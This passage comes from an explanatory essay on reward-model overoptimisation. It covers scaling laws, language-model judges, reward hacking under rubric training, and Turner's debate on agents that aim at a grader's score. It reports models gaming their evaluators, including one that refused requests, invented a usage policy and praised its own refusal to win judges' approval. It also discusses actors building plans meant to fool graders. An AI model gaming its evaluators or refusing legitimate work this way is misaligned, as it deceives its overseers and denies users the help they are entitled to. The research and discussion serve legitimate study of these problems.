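| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Best-of-10 already achieves 83% of the largest possible gain with a fifteenth of the samples, so stopping early gives up little. But the flatness also means that an assessor who tests only up to n = 1,000 could easily mistake the 5% loss for noise.

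One can estimate the constants by dividing each measured gain by d and plotting the result against d. If the best-of-n formula holds, the points lie on a straight line with intercept α and slope −β. For reinforcement learning, the horizontal axis is log d instead. If the points bend away from the line, the formula is unreliable for predicting gains from stronger searches.

### Model size, data and fresh labels

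Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, though α and β didn't follow a simple formula as the amount of data increased. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a much better gold score, but making four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal loss on held-out pairs are equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

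Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. Adding a penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

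The proxy score is a better scale than KL divergence for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. The two methods' gold-score curves look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

A developer can also collect new labels as the model changes. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With β = 0.25 and d = 2, four rounds would add about 0.69. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances add. They did not test it, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

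### Why true value falls when errors look light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed scores in the reward models they tested. Yet Gao and colleagues saw true value fall, which independent, normally distributed errors would not cause. They mainly suspect that optimisation produces outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

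A calculation shows how this can happen without any heavy tail. Let L be the length of an answer in standard deviations above the average, and suppose L is normally distributed. Suppose the true value is V = L − L²/4, so extra length helps up to L = 2 and then hurts, while the proxy's score is U = L.

| Search | Average score U | Average true value V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 0.86 |
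| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 0.89 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.58 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 4.86 | −1.07 |

The scores are exactly normal. The error, L²/4, exceeds x with a probability that shrinks roughly as e^(−2x), so it is light-tailed too, and testing either tail would not reveal the problem. The harm arises because the proxy overrates very long answers most and also ranks them highest. An assessor can detect this by plotting errors against scores. The winning length grows roughly as 1.4d, so true value follows roughly 1.4d − 0.5d², the shape Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n.

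### How much more preference data helps

Gao and colleagues found no formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They assume that the true values of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Two separate limits then apply to the gain.

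- **Divergence.** A policy within K nats of the starting model can raise average true value by at most σ√(2K).
- **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can at best pick the best of these, which gains at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

Together, the limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

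Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit, with either exact or noisy labels. With 300,000 comparisons and 1% of the answers relevant, the data limit is 4.17σ, and divergence beyond 8.7 nats brings no further benefit. Doubling the comparisons raises the limit only to 4.33σ and the useful divergence to 9.4 nats. In best-of-n, the extra 0.7 nats correspond to doubling n.

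This theory explains why the gain has a ceiling but not why true value falls after the peak. The proxy in the proof gives each answer its exact expected value given the labels, so optimising it does not lower true value on average, whereas optimising a trained reward model might.

#### The experiment

The gold evaluator was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain best-of-n achieved on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

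The researchers fitted these peaks with a + b × f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each formula accounts for. To make the noisy labels, they drew each preference from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
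| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

With clean labels, the √(log M) fit reached 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The fits were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning that gives more weight to high-scoring answers.

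The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) from log M only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. For the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit about equally well. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. On the √(log M) curve, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 would add only about 9% as much improvement as going from 600 to 300,000 did.

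The researchers increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest, so variety may matter as much as quantity. The number of training updates also grew with M. Each update used 600 comparisons and training made one pass through the data, so the proxy trained on the smallest data set received one update and the proxy trained on the largest received 500. Gao and colleagues' control with repeated passes suggests that more updates alone do not explain the benefit of more data, but it used different models.

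### Measuring wins instead of average value

How well a search method appears to perform also depends on the measure of success. Huang and colleagues earlier judged best-of-n by average true reward and found it statistically suboptimal, even with a well-chosen n. Sriraman and Block judge it by win rate, the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the reference model, with ties counting half. They argue that win rate suits chatbots better because people compare answers and never supply a numerical true reward.

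They measure the proxy's error in the same way, as the rate ε at which it misorders pairs of the reference model's answers. Up to constant factors, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of a chosen target policy's by at most

n × ε × log(1/ε) + (the part of the target that n samples cannot reproduce).

The first term is the loss due to overoptimisation. Since no answer becomes more than n times as probable, misordered pairs become at most about n times as common. The second term shrinks as n grows. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can do much better in the worst case than best-of-n with the best n. In this setting, the more complicated method that Huang and colleagues recommended can do much worse.

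Best-of-n is therefore a better method than the earlier result suggested, but it still needs a limit on n. A variant that picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples keeps the first term from growing with n. The bound is of little use for setting n. A shortfall in win rate can never exceed 1, but if a reward model misorders 17% of pairs, n × ε already exceeds 1 at n = 6.

Win rate also ignores how much better or worse an answer is. A system that gives a slightly better answer 99 times in 100 and a disastrous one the other time has a win rate of 99%. The earlier negative result relied on rare answers with extreme values like these, which hardly affect win rate. Even with a perfect evaluator, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, so the rate is already 94% at n = 16 and can rise little further. Win rate is a reasonable measure for ordinary chat, but an assessor concerned about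 rare, very bad plans needs average true value and a separate count of the worst cases.

### Language-model judges and rubrics

Many developers now replace the trained reward model with a language model that judges answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each prompt. The same rise and fall occurs with these judges. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much and supplied the gold score. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% within 600 steps.

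Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in a stronger judge would shift the whole gold curve but not make it decline. They concede that errors that change as the model changes could produce a false decline. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step made the decline smaller. With this change, the gold score on the science questions ended near 53%, and its peak was no lower.

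Using a more accurate training judge helps more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini and a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, against a panel of three frontier models. On medical answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. During medical training, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

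They also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, that gap stopped closing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Each configuration had only one training run, so the method needs testing elsewhere.

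Some gains from rubrics are real. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports improvements in a system that retrieves information and writes answers from it. The improvements held up when two judges from different model families scored the answers without seeing the rubric.

### Imperfect checkers of mathematics and code

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of training with automatic checkers and judges. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. If errors are random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

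J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

In one study, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under a correct checker. At 50%, J is zero and the model learned nothing. Another model collapsed at 30%, so tolerance varies between models.

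Evaluator errors do far more damage when the model being trained can trigger them. When researchers made a checker for arithmetic tasks wrongly accept answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When a model was trained against a language-model judge whose scores were easily swayed by stock openings, 94% of outputs ended up consisting only of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

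Whether a model finds such a fault depends on how often it produces the trigger and how reliably the trigger raises the reward. An error in the arithmetic checker that occurred only half the time went unexploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying this, in which researchers plant known biases in a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this kind in which models began exploiting six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

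Some natural faults stay harmless. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised training reward by 8.4 points while accuracy on better tests hardly changed, and the share of false passes did not grow over 800 steps. Best-of-n performance in mathematics also tends to level off. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy generally rose with n under both automatic and manual checking, but a gap between the two persisted. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a case where the samples included a correct answer for 98% of problems, but majority voting chose correctly on only about 43%.

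An error rate measured on a fixed set of answers therefore predicts little about training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted reward alongside the training reward. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### When the gold evaluator is wrong

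The method measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold evaluator. Gao and colleagues state that it leaves out any gap between the gold evaluator and what people want, and later experiments show that this second gap can be large.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold evaluator and labelled data for smaller judges. When models were trained against judges that gave a score directly, their gold scores rose and then fell, as usual. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring kept earning high gold scores. The researchers read the outputs and found that a model had earned these scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a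 public benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A gold score that never falls can therefore mean that optimisation has found a fault shared by both evaluators.

A panel of judges offers less protection than its size suggests. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges provide about as much independent information as two. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, language-model judges underestimated how many accepted mathematical answers were wrong, compared with human experts.

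The gold evaluator's instructions can also change which model it prefers. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of three judge models used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical prompts. When the panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

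The gold evaluator should therefore differ from the proxy in its instructions as well as its model family, and people should read outputs from the strongest stage of the search. Reading even a few dozen would probably have exposed the invented policies.

### From short answers to long plans

Nearly all of these measurements concern single answers. Aouad and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and Liu and colleagues to 2,048. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for long agent tasks, but no study of how those checkers' errors affect training.

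The published constants may not apply to such tasks. A gold evaluator can judge a short answer by reading it, but to judge a plan it has to predict what the actions will cause, and those predictions get worse as plans get longer. Experiments on single answers also can't show hacks that take several steps to set up. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the laws may no longer hold once models can.

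For an agent, the assessor has to repeat the measurement on the agent's own tasks, at the horizon the agent will use, with observed results as the gold standard wherever possible. Each point on the curve then requires many completed tasks, so the tested range will be much smaller than the 60,000 samples per prompt that Gao and colleagues used.

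## Decide whether the agent should aim at the evaluation or the thing evaluated

An agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors if it wants a high score, but not if it wants good results. An assessor who has measured those errors therefore also needs to know what the agent is aiming at. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, at first with Garrett Baker, that designers should give up on agents whose main aim is a high score from an evaluator. Other researchers disputed almost every step of the argument, and some steps withstood the criticism much better than others.

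### The argument against grader-optimisers

Turner criticises a design with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. Designers who want diamonds would build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, then train an actor to aim for plans with high scores. Turner argues that this design will stop producing diamonds once the actor is capable enough.

1. The actor has one main goal, a high grade. It looks for the plan p with the largest U(p).
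2. The grader makes mistakes. Some plans get high grades because something in them misleads it.
3. The number of plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With enough steps and a rich choice of actions, some misleading plan will outscore every honest one.
4. A capable actor can work out how the grader judges plans and construct a misleading one. It has no reason to hold back, because diamonds matter to it only when they raise the grade.
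5. The actor therefore carries out a plan that fools the grader, and the risk grows with its ability.

In step 4, the actor deliberately looks for the evaluator's errors, which does not happen in the optimizer's curse. Suppose the evaluator overrates any plan containing one particular run of six actions. A system that draws 1,000 six-step plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of drawing that run, whereas an actor that works out which run misleads the evaluator needs to write only one plan.

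The same concern applies to any model that developers use to train or oversee another. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the main system is more likely to exploit this helper model if it has an incentive to, for example when the helper supplies its training signal, or if it has become aware of its situation. The risk also depends on how much computation the main system can use to develop an exploit.

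Turner thinks the trouble is that the agent wants high evaluations, which are a different kind of thing from diamonds, and not that the grader is a slightly inaccurate stand-in for diamonds. He imagines two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. Both would still make diamonds if they became vastly more intelligent, but an agent that wanted high diamond evaluations would not. Turner also thinks a secure grader for a simpler goal, such as petting dogs or planting flowers, would be about as hard to build as one for human values, and he takes this as a sign that the design is at fault.

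Turner's claim concerns graders that have to judge what a long series of actions in the real world will lead to, and it is plausible for those. It does not extend to every grader, since a program can check a finished game of noughts and crosses without error.

### The two children

Turner illustrates the argument with a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, which Turner calls value-child, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which Turner calls evaluation-child.

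At first both boys do their homework. Evaluation-child chooses his plans using a mental model of his mother, which predicts the results of each plan and rates it. As he gets cleverer, he notices patterns in the ratings. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that put him near the gym teacher get slightly inflated ratings. He works a little less and spends more time at the gym. Eventually he understands the rating procedure well enough to write it out as a program. He finds that drawing strange marks on a blackboard, with his head tilted at a certain angle, gets a rating of 10 million, while good behaviour gets 8 or 9.

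Value-child could learn about the blackboard too, but he would have no use for it, because drawing the marks isn't hard work. He also wants to keep working hard when he is older, so he tries to protect that value from change.

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would make a child care about hard work in this way. Turner replied that he did not know how to do it perfectly, but suggested well-timed praise and sweets. He also noted that some people do care about working hard, so minds of this kind are possible. The parable therefore compares two minds that are already formed and leaves out how hard it would be to produce each, which much of the later dispute was about.

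### What the argument leaves alone

Turner objects to a trained agent caring about its grades, but not to grading an agent during training. Grading changes the agent's habits of thought and does not necessarily make it care about grades. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does so in practice.

He also accepts planning in which the agent scores its own plans. For example, a man might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. The man would be a grader-optimiser only if his one goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. Many readers missed this distinction, and in December 2022 Turner added a definition that requires the grader's output to be the main or only quantity the actor optimises.

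An actor could exploit a grader's errors without physically tampering with the grader. The grader can even be imaginary. For example, a plan's grade could be the rating that Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while. No actor can bribe or rewire Einstein now, but it could still look for a plan that he would misjudge.

Two further exceptions came out in discussion. One reader described a rule that gives a score of 1 for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. A system that maximises this score will sit and chew gum in that way. Turner agreed, and restricted his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. He also expects little trouble when an agent chooses among a few simple actions, because few of them could mislead anyone. But if a single action can be three paragraphs of English, there are many more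 ways to manipulate, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a length of 300 allow more than 10^1351 possible actions.

The argument therefore applies only in part to MONA. MONA uses approval as a training signal, so the objection applies only if the trained agent comes to aim at approval for its own sake. MONA still leaves the agent an incentive to influence the next approval, which is the incentive Turner describes when the agent has many possible actions.

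### Whether a grader can be secure

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. Both figures are personal estimates, not the result of a calculation.

Turner thinks a grader can't be counted on to stay ahead of an actor that knows how the grader works. This goes against the common hope that the grader can keep its lead as both improve, because judging plans is easier than inventing them. A person grading plans for making diamonds could be fooled by an equally clever person who wants only a high grade, and Turner sees no reason why the contest should become fairer as both get smarter. He doesn't think using several graders would help, since the actor would then try to trick all of them. The evidence on panels of judges supports him, because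 judges tend to share their mistakes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Turner was imagining a needlessly weak grader. If the grader receives only a finished plan, such as an instruction to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the actor can easily hide the plan's purpose. A better grader would also receive all the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the actor's whole training history. It could reject any plan that would make the actor much more intelligent without improving the grader to match. The grader would not have to be free of errors, as long as the actor could not exploit them.

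Giving the grader access to the actor's reasoning is an improvement if the record shows the reasoning the actor actually used. An actor that can write a misleading plan may also be able to write misleading reasons for it, so Shah's grader needs a way to read the actor's thinking that the actor cannot fake. Turner's percentages are reasonable for a fixed grader that sees only plans, but they apply much less to a grader with reliable access to the actor's thinking.

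Turner had imagined people who spend 5,000 years evaluating each plan. Dai proposed a different defence, in which he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI assistants without looking at the plan, then return an error instead of a grade if he still could not evaluate it safely. Turner answered that the actor would still win unless the whole procedure, including the decision to return an error, was robust for every possible plan.

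Refusal makes the grader's job easier, because recognising that a plan is too hard to judge takes less skill than judging it. The protection this gives depends on the search. In the counting example, a million of the trillion twelve-step plans have a false top score. If the grader refuses 99.99% of those, a hundred remain, and an exhaustive search will still choose one. A search that samples 1,000 plans at random has only a 0.1% chance of finding a falsely top-scoring plan even without refusal, and refusal lowers that to one in ten million.

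Turner raised another difficulty, which arises even if no plan is designed to fool anyone. He imagined being a simulated person who must decide whether a kind-hearted plan that includes helping at a soup kitchen is worth 20 or 0.1. The person cannot see the scores given to other plans, so the scale will vary, and the actor can pick whichever plan the person happened to score in a generous mood. This is the ordinary optimizer's curse, and designers can reduce it by having the grader compare each plan with a fixed reference plan.

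### A design that works against itself

Turner also objects that the actor and the grader work against each other. He cites the non-adversarial principle, a rule of thumb from AI safety that designers should not build a computation that tries to defeat them, even if they expect to stop it. A grader-optimiser uses computation to trick the grader, and the grader uses more to resist, so the design wastes computation even when the grader succeeds.

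Shah objected that the conflict depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and that a grader-optimiser considered by itself has nothing wrong with it. Turner had described a man, Bill, who only wants to believe that he has acquired diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself more effectively. Shah saw this as a coherent goal, which Bill might even pursue carefully by first checking that electrodes in his brain would not change him into somebody else. Bill's behaviour is a failure only to someone who wanted real diamonds.

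Shah argued that an agent with a value target has the same problem once its designers are considered. The designers try to make the agent's values match their own, while the agent searches for whatever satisfies the values it actually has. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, made the same objection using the example of a programmer who wants an agent to make diamonds. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, and if its concept differs from the programmer's, it may find what it would call a brilliant way to make diamonds and the programmer would call a loophole. This conflict is easy to overlook when the programmer is left out of the description.

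Turner replied that an agent can have different values from a person without searching for cases where those values differ. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child is not looking for drinks that Turner would dislike. An AI that wanted paperclips could do terrible harm by taking resources that people need, but he did not regard that as a case of the optimizer's curse.

Charles Foster, who defended Turner's position, added that an agent has no incentive to widen the gap between its values and human ones. Shah showed that the same is true of a grader-optimiser. It doesn't prefer a bad plan to a good one with the same high grade, and it has no incentive to make its grader less accurate.

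The two sides are partly talking about different errors. An evaluator can be wrong about what a plan will cause or about which outcomes are good. Foster drew this distinction when he split a grader into a part that predicts outcomes and a part that scores them.

| Error | Agent that aims at the grade | Agent that aims at diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator expects diamonds from a plan that will produce none | Benefits from the error and has a reason to seek it out | Loses by the error and has a reason to correct it |
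| The evaluator counts clear quartz as diamond | Benefits from the error | Makes quartz and sees nothing wrong |

Turner is right about the first row. An agent with a value target has a motive to find and remove its own mistaken predictions, while a grader-optimiser has the opposite motive. Shah and Byrnes are right about the second row. An agent with the wrong concept of a diamond will not correct that concept, and if quartz is easier to make, the agent will make quartz through ordinary efficient planning, without any wish to deceive.

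In Shah's best example, which falls between the rows of the table, an agent with fleets of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. Even a saving of 0.001% is large at that scale, so the agent has a reason to ask how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. Many such savings would push production towards stones that barely count as diamonds. Foster answered that an agent devoted to diamonds would look first for savings that raised no such doubt, or would fix a purity threshold before changing anything. Either response is sensible, but it protects only the agent's existing concept of a diamond.

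Byrnes also argued that Turner's case applies only to simple, fixed graders subjected to a huge search. A grader might consist of a billion patterns with a score for each, and it would still work after losing a few of them, as a person's values would. Its designers could update it, or make it give lower scores to plans that looked suspicious. After the two talked, Turner attributed their disagreement to his own unclear writing.

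In a later comment, Byrnes wrote that nearly everyone uses a grader in the sense of choosing plans that feel like good ideas, but only a hedonist plans in order to have that good feeling. Turner had no objection. Both sides therefore accept that a capable agent will contain some evaluator, but they disagree about how much safer the agent is if it treats the evaluator's output as information instead of as the goal.

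### Searching every possible plan

Turner also argues against the idea that an ideal agent considers every possible plan and takes the best. A search over all plans includes every plan that would mislead the evaluator, and he gives examples for three kinds of evaluator. The idea is appealing because considering an extra plan seems harmless, since the agent can ignore it if it is no better than the others. Turner agrees that this reasoning is sound for a handful of everyday plans.

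| Evaluator | What a full search might choose |
|---|---|
| People who think about each plan for 5,000 years | A sequence of actions that impairs their judgement and makes them report a huge number |
| A model that counts the diamonds expected in 100 years | Diamonds that exist only around the time of the count, or a plan that the model predicts badly |
| The strength of the agent's own response to the idea of diamonds | An object that triggers the response strongly and is not a diamond |

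The third example applies to an agent that does value diamonds. If it searched for whatever most strongly activated its own concept of a diamond, it would fail as badly as a grader-optimiser. Turner therefore denies that values are things to maximise. He describes a value as an influence on decisions that certain situations activate, and calls this influence a shard. For example, someone who loves sweets buys them when hungry and walks towards them in a shop, but their brain may not contain a number that would reach its maximum if their life were full of sweets.

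One critic found this unhelpful as advice. Generating plans and choosing the one with the best score is useful, so people will do it, and models may learn to do it internally without being asked. The critic knew of no safe substitute that was equally powerful, so researchers would have to make planning safe instead of telling people to avoid it.

Turner replied that he expects capable agents to plan, and that he had no way of getting the benefits of search without its risks. A powerful value-child with bad values would kill people. He claimed that certain designs add the problem of securing an evaluator against every plan, and that designers can avoid adding it. Dai worried that an agent which avoided full search would lose to a competitor that used it. Turner thought the agent using full search would be at a disadvantage, because it would waste effort defending its evaluator against plans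 that nobody needed to consider. How much a weaker search reduces performance depends on the task, and measuring this is a better way to settle the disagreement than either argument.

No real system compares all long plans, so in practice it matters how a system comes to consider the few that it does. Turner says he rarely considers more than three plans at a time. Shah pointed out that a small number gives no safety by itself, because safety depends on how the three were produced. Choosing among three random candidates can at most triple the probability of selecting a misleading plan. If training has already made that plan a million times more probable, the short list offers almost no protection. An assessor should therefore count the selection that went into the plan generator as part of the search.

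### Why a reflective agent might avoid fooling itself

Turner's proposal depends on reflection, by which he means an agent's ability to predict the effects of its own thinking. Such an agent can treat "think about plans of this kind" as an action with consequences. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds could search for plans by simulating a hostile superintelligence, which would argue for whatever plan served its own goals. The agent predicts that running the simulation would leave it deceived and with fewer diamonds, so it works on better methods of diamond synthesis instead. It gives a low score to examining the deceptive plan's details, even though it might give the plan itself an enormous score if it did examine them.

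Vivek Hebbar, another alignment researcher, offered a more formal version. Suppose the agent's evaluator is meant to approximate some ideal standard, and the agent knows this. A good evaluator will give a low score to the plan "search very widely and do whatever the evaluator scores highest", because that search is likely to turn up the evaluator's own mistakes. Turner liked the conclusion but rejected the ideal standard. He thinks a person's values consist of many learned influences, with no hidden ideal behind them.

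Turner wrote a speculative account of value-child's first day at school to show how this could work. The boy's friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream in maths class and learn less. He therefore looks for a way to remove the cause, so he asks one of the friends about a homework problem and starts to walk away. He never asks himself which plan he would later rate as the most hard-working.

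#### The pseudocode

Turner also sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. It works as follows.

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing. Use the world model to predict the results, and score them by the diamonds they contain.
2. Ask a generative model for five possible changes to the plan.
3. For each change, predict the results of the changed plan and score them in the same way.
4. If a changed plan scores higher than the current one, adopt it and look for further changes.
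5. When no more improvements turn up, carry out the plan. The plan may itself be to run a different kind of search.

Step 3 of the printed code mistakenly predicts the results of the old plan, but Turner's comments make the intention clear. As written, the code would never adopt a change. Turner called the sketch preliminary and said it leaves a lot out.

Step 5 lets the agent reflect on its own search. "Run this kind of search" is itself a plan, so the agent scores it before doing it and can reject a search it expects to be misled by. This is the loop's only check on errors, and it depends on the accuracy of the world model's prediction.

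The loop is also exposed to the usual chance errors, and this exposure grows with the number of changes it considers. Once the agent adopts an overrated plan, it tends to keep it, because the loop accepts only changes that raise the score.

Shah thought this program was a grader-optimiser, because the generator and the loop together seemed to have no purpose except to raise the output of the diamond-scoring function. Turner answered that improving a plan step by step is very different from finding the plan with the highest score. Ordinary neural network training also reduces error step by step, and often stops far from the minimum. He said the program would be a grader-optimiser if it scored plans by the predicted output of its diamond-scoring component instead of the predicted number of diamonds.

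Two plans show the difference. Plan A will make 1,000 diamonds, and the component will score it 1,000. Plan B will make none, but will mislead the component into scoring it 10,000. If the world model predicts both outcomes correctly, an agent that wants diamonds chooses A and an agent that wants the component's output chooses B. But if the world model mistakenly predicts 10,000 diamonds from B, both agents choose B. Shah's reply amounts to this last case. Both designs choose plans by the output of some predictive model, and their safety depends on whether that model predicts the deception.

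Turner added that the two agents would think of different plans in the first place. An agent rewarded in training for a high output from the component would learn tricks for raising that output, and might readily propose studying the component's code. An agent trained to make diamonds would mostly propose ways of making them. Shah accepted this, but observed that the argument now depended on what the training had rewarded, which Turner had set aside at the start. Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of the distinction he wanted to draw.

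The sketch therefore suggests that an agent with a value target does better than a grader-optimiser on errors it can foresee, but that for other errors, the number and source of the plans it considers matter more than its aim.

#### People who fool themselves

Humans are the best available test of Turner's claim, since they reflect on their own thinking and care about real things. Dai pointed out that they still fall for scams, cults and strange ideologies. Turner attributed most of these cases to other people, who design ideas to win converts. Dai thought many came from sincere attempts to answer hard questions, with no deceiver involved. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter as many dangerous ideas.

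Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but he did not think this affected his original point, which was about agents that seek such thoughts out. He had also agreed with another commenter that value-child can make serious mistakes. In the commenter's example, the boy reads a popular book on neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him work harder, which would kill him. Turner added that one part of a mind can mislead another, as when a desire for luxury leads someone to believe that buying a golden laptop will help the economy. He expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to settle such internal conflicts.

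Reflection gives partial protection, which weakens as a broader search turns up more falsely scored plans. Suppose that an agent double-checks its highest-scoring plan, recognises a false score 99% of the time, and moves on to the next plan whenever it rejects one. If one falsely scored plan ranks above all the good ones, the agent has a 1% chance of being fooled. If ten do, the chance is about 10%, and if a hundred do, it is about 63%. These figures assume that the checks fail independently. If the agent had a blind spot that covered all the falsely scored plans, the check would be useless, however often the agent repeated it.

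Dai's objection therefore doesn't show that aiming at the grade is just as good, because a grader-optimiser gains nothing from such a check. But it does count against Turner's stronger expectation that a reflective agent will avoid the worst of the optimizer's curse by default.

### Instilling a value also takes oversight

Shah's most important objection is that to give an agent the right values, designers must judge accurately what it is doing and why, which a good grader must also do. Designers who reward an agent for making diamonds will sometimes reward the wrong thing. If the agent gets the reward by holding a photograph of diamonds in front of the camera, it may come to value pictures of diamonds. If the designers reward it for planning to make pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz.

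Foster replied that the grader route requires both a grader that the actor cannot exploit and an actor that wants that grader's approval. The value route requires only an agent that wants diamonds. After training, such an agent can improve its own judgement, and the designers no longer need a procedure that scores every plan correctly.

Shah thought that instilling the right values and building a robust grader both depend on accurately evaluating what the model produces. Solving that problem would let designers do both, and without a solution they would probably fail whichever approach they chose. He noticed that a solution that is 80% good might be enough to instil values, while a grader under attack might need one that is more than 99% good, which could weaken his argument.

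A training signal only has to be accurate on the behaviour that occurs in training, while a grader has to be accurate on whatever a more capable actor later constructs to beat it. Suppose designers reward 100,000 episodes and get one in a thousand wrong. The agent then learns from 100 wrong rewards and 99,900 right ones. With the same error rate, a grader would misjudge a billion of a trillion possible plans, and an actor could exploit those errors.

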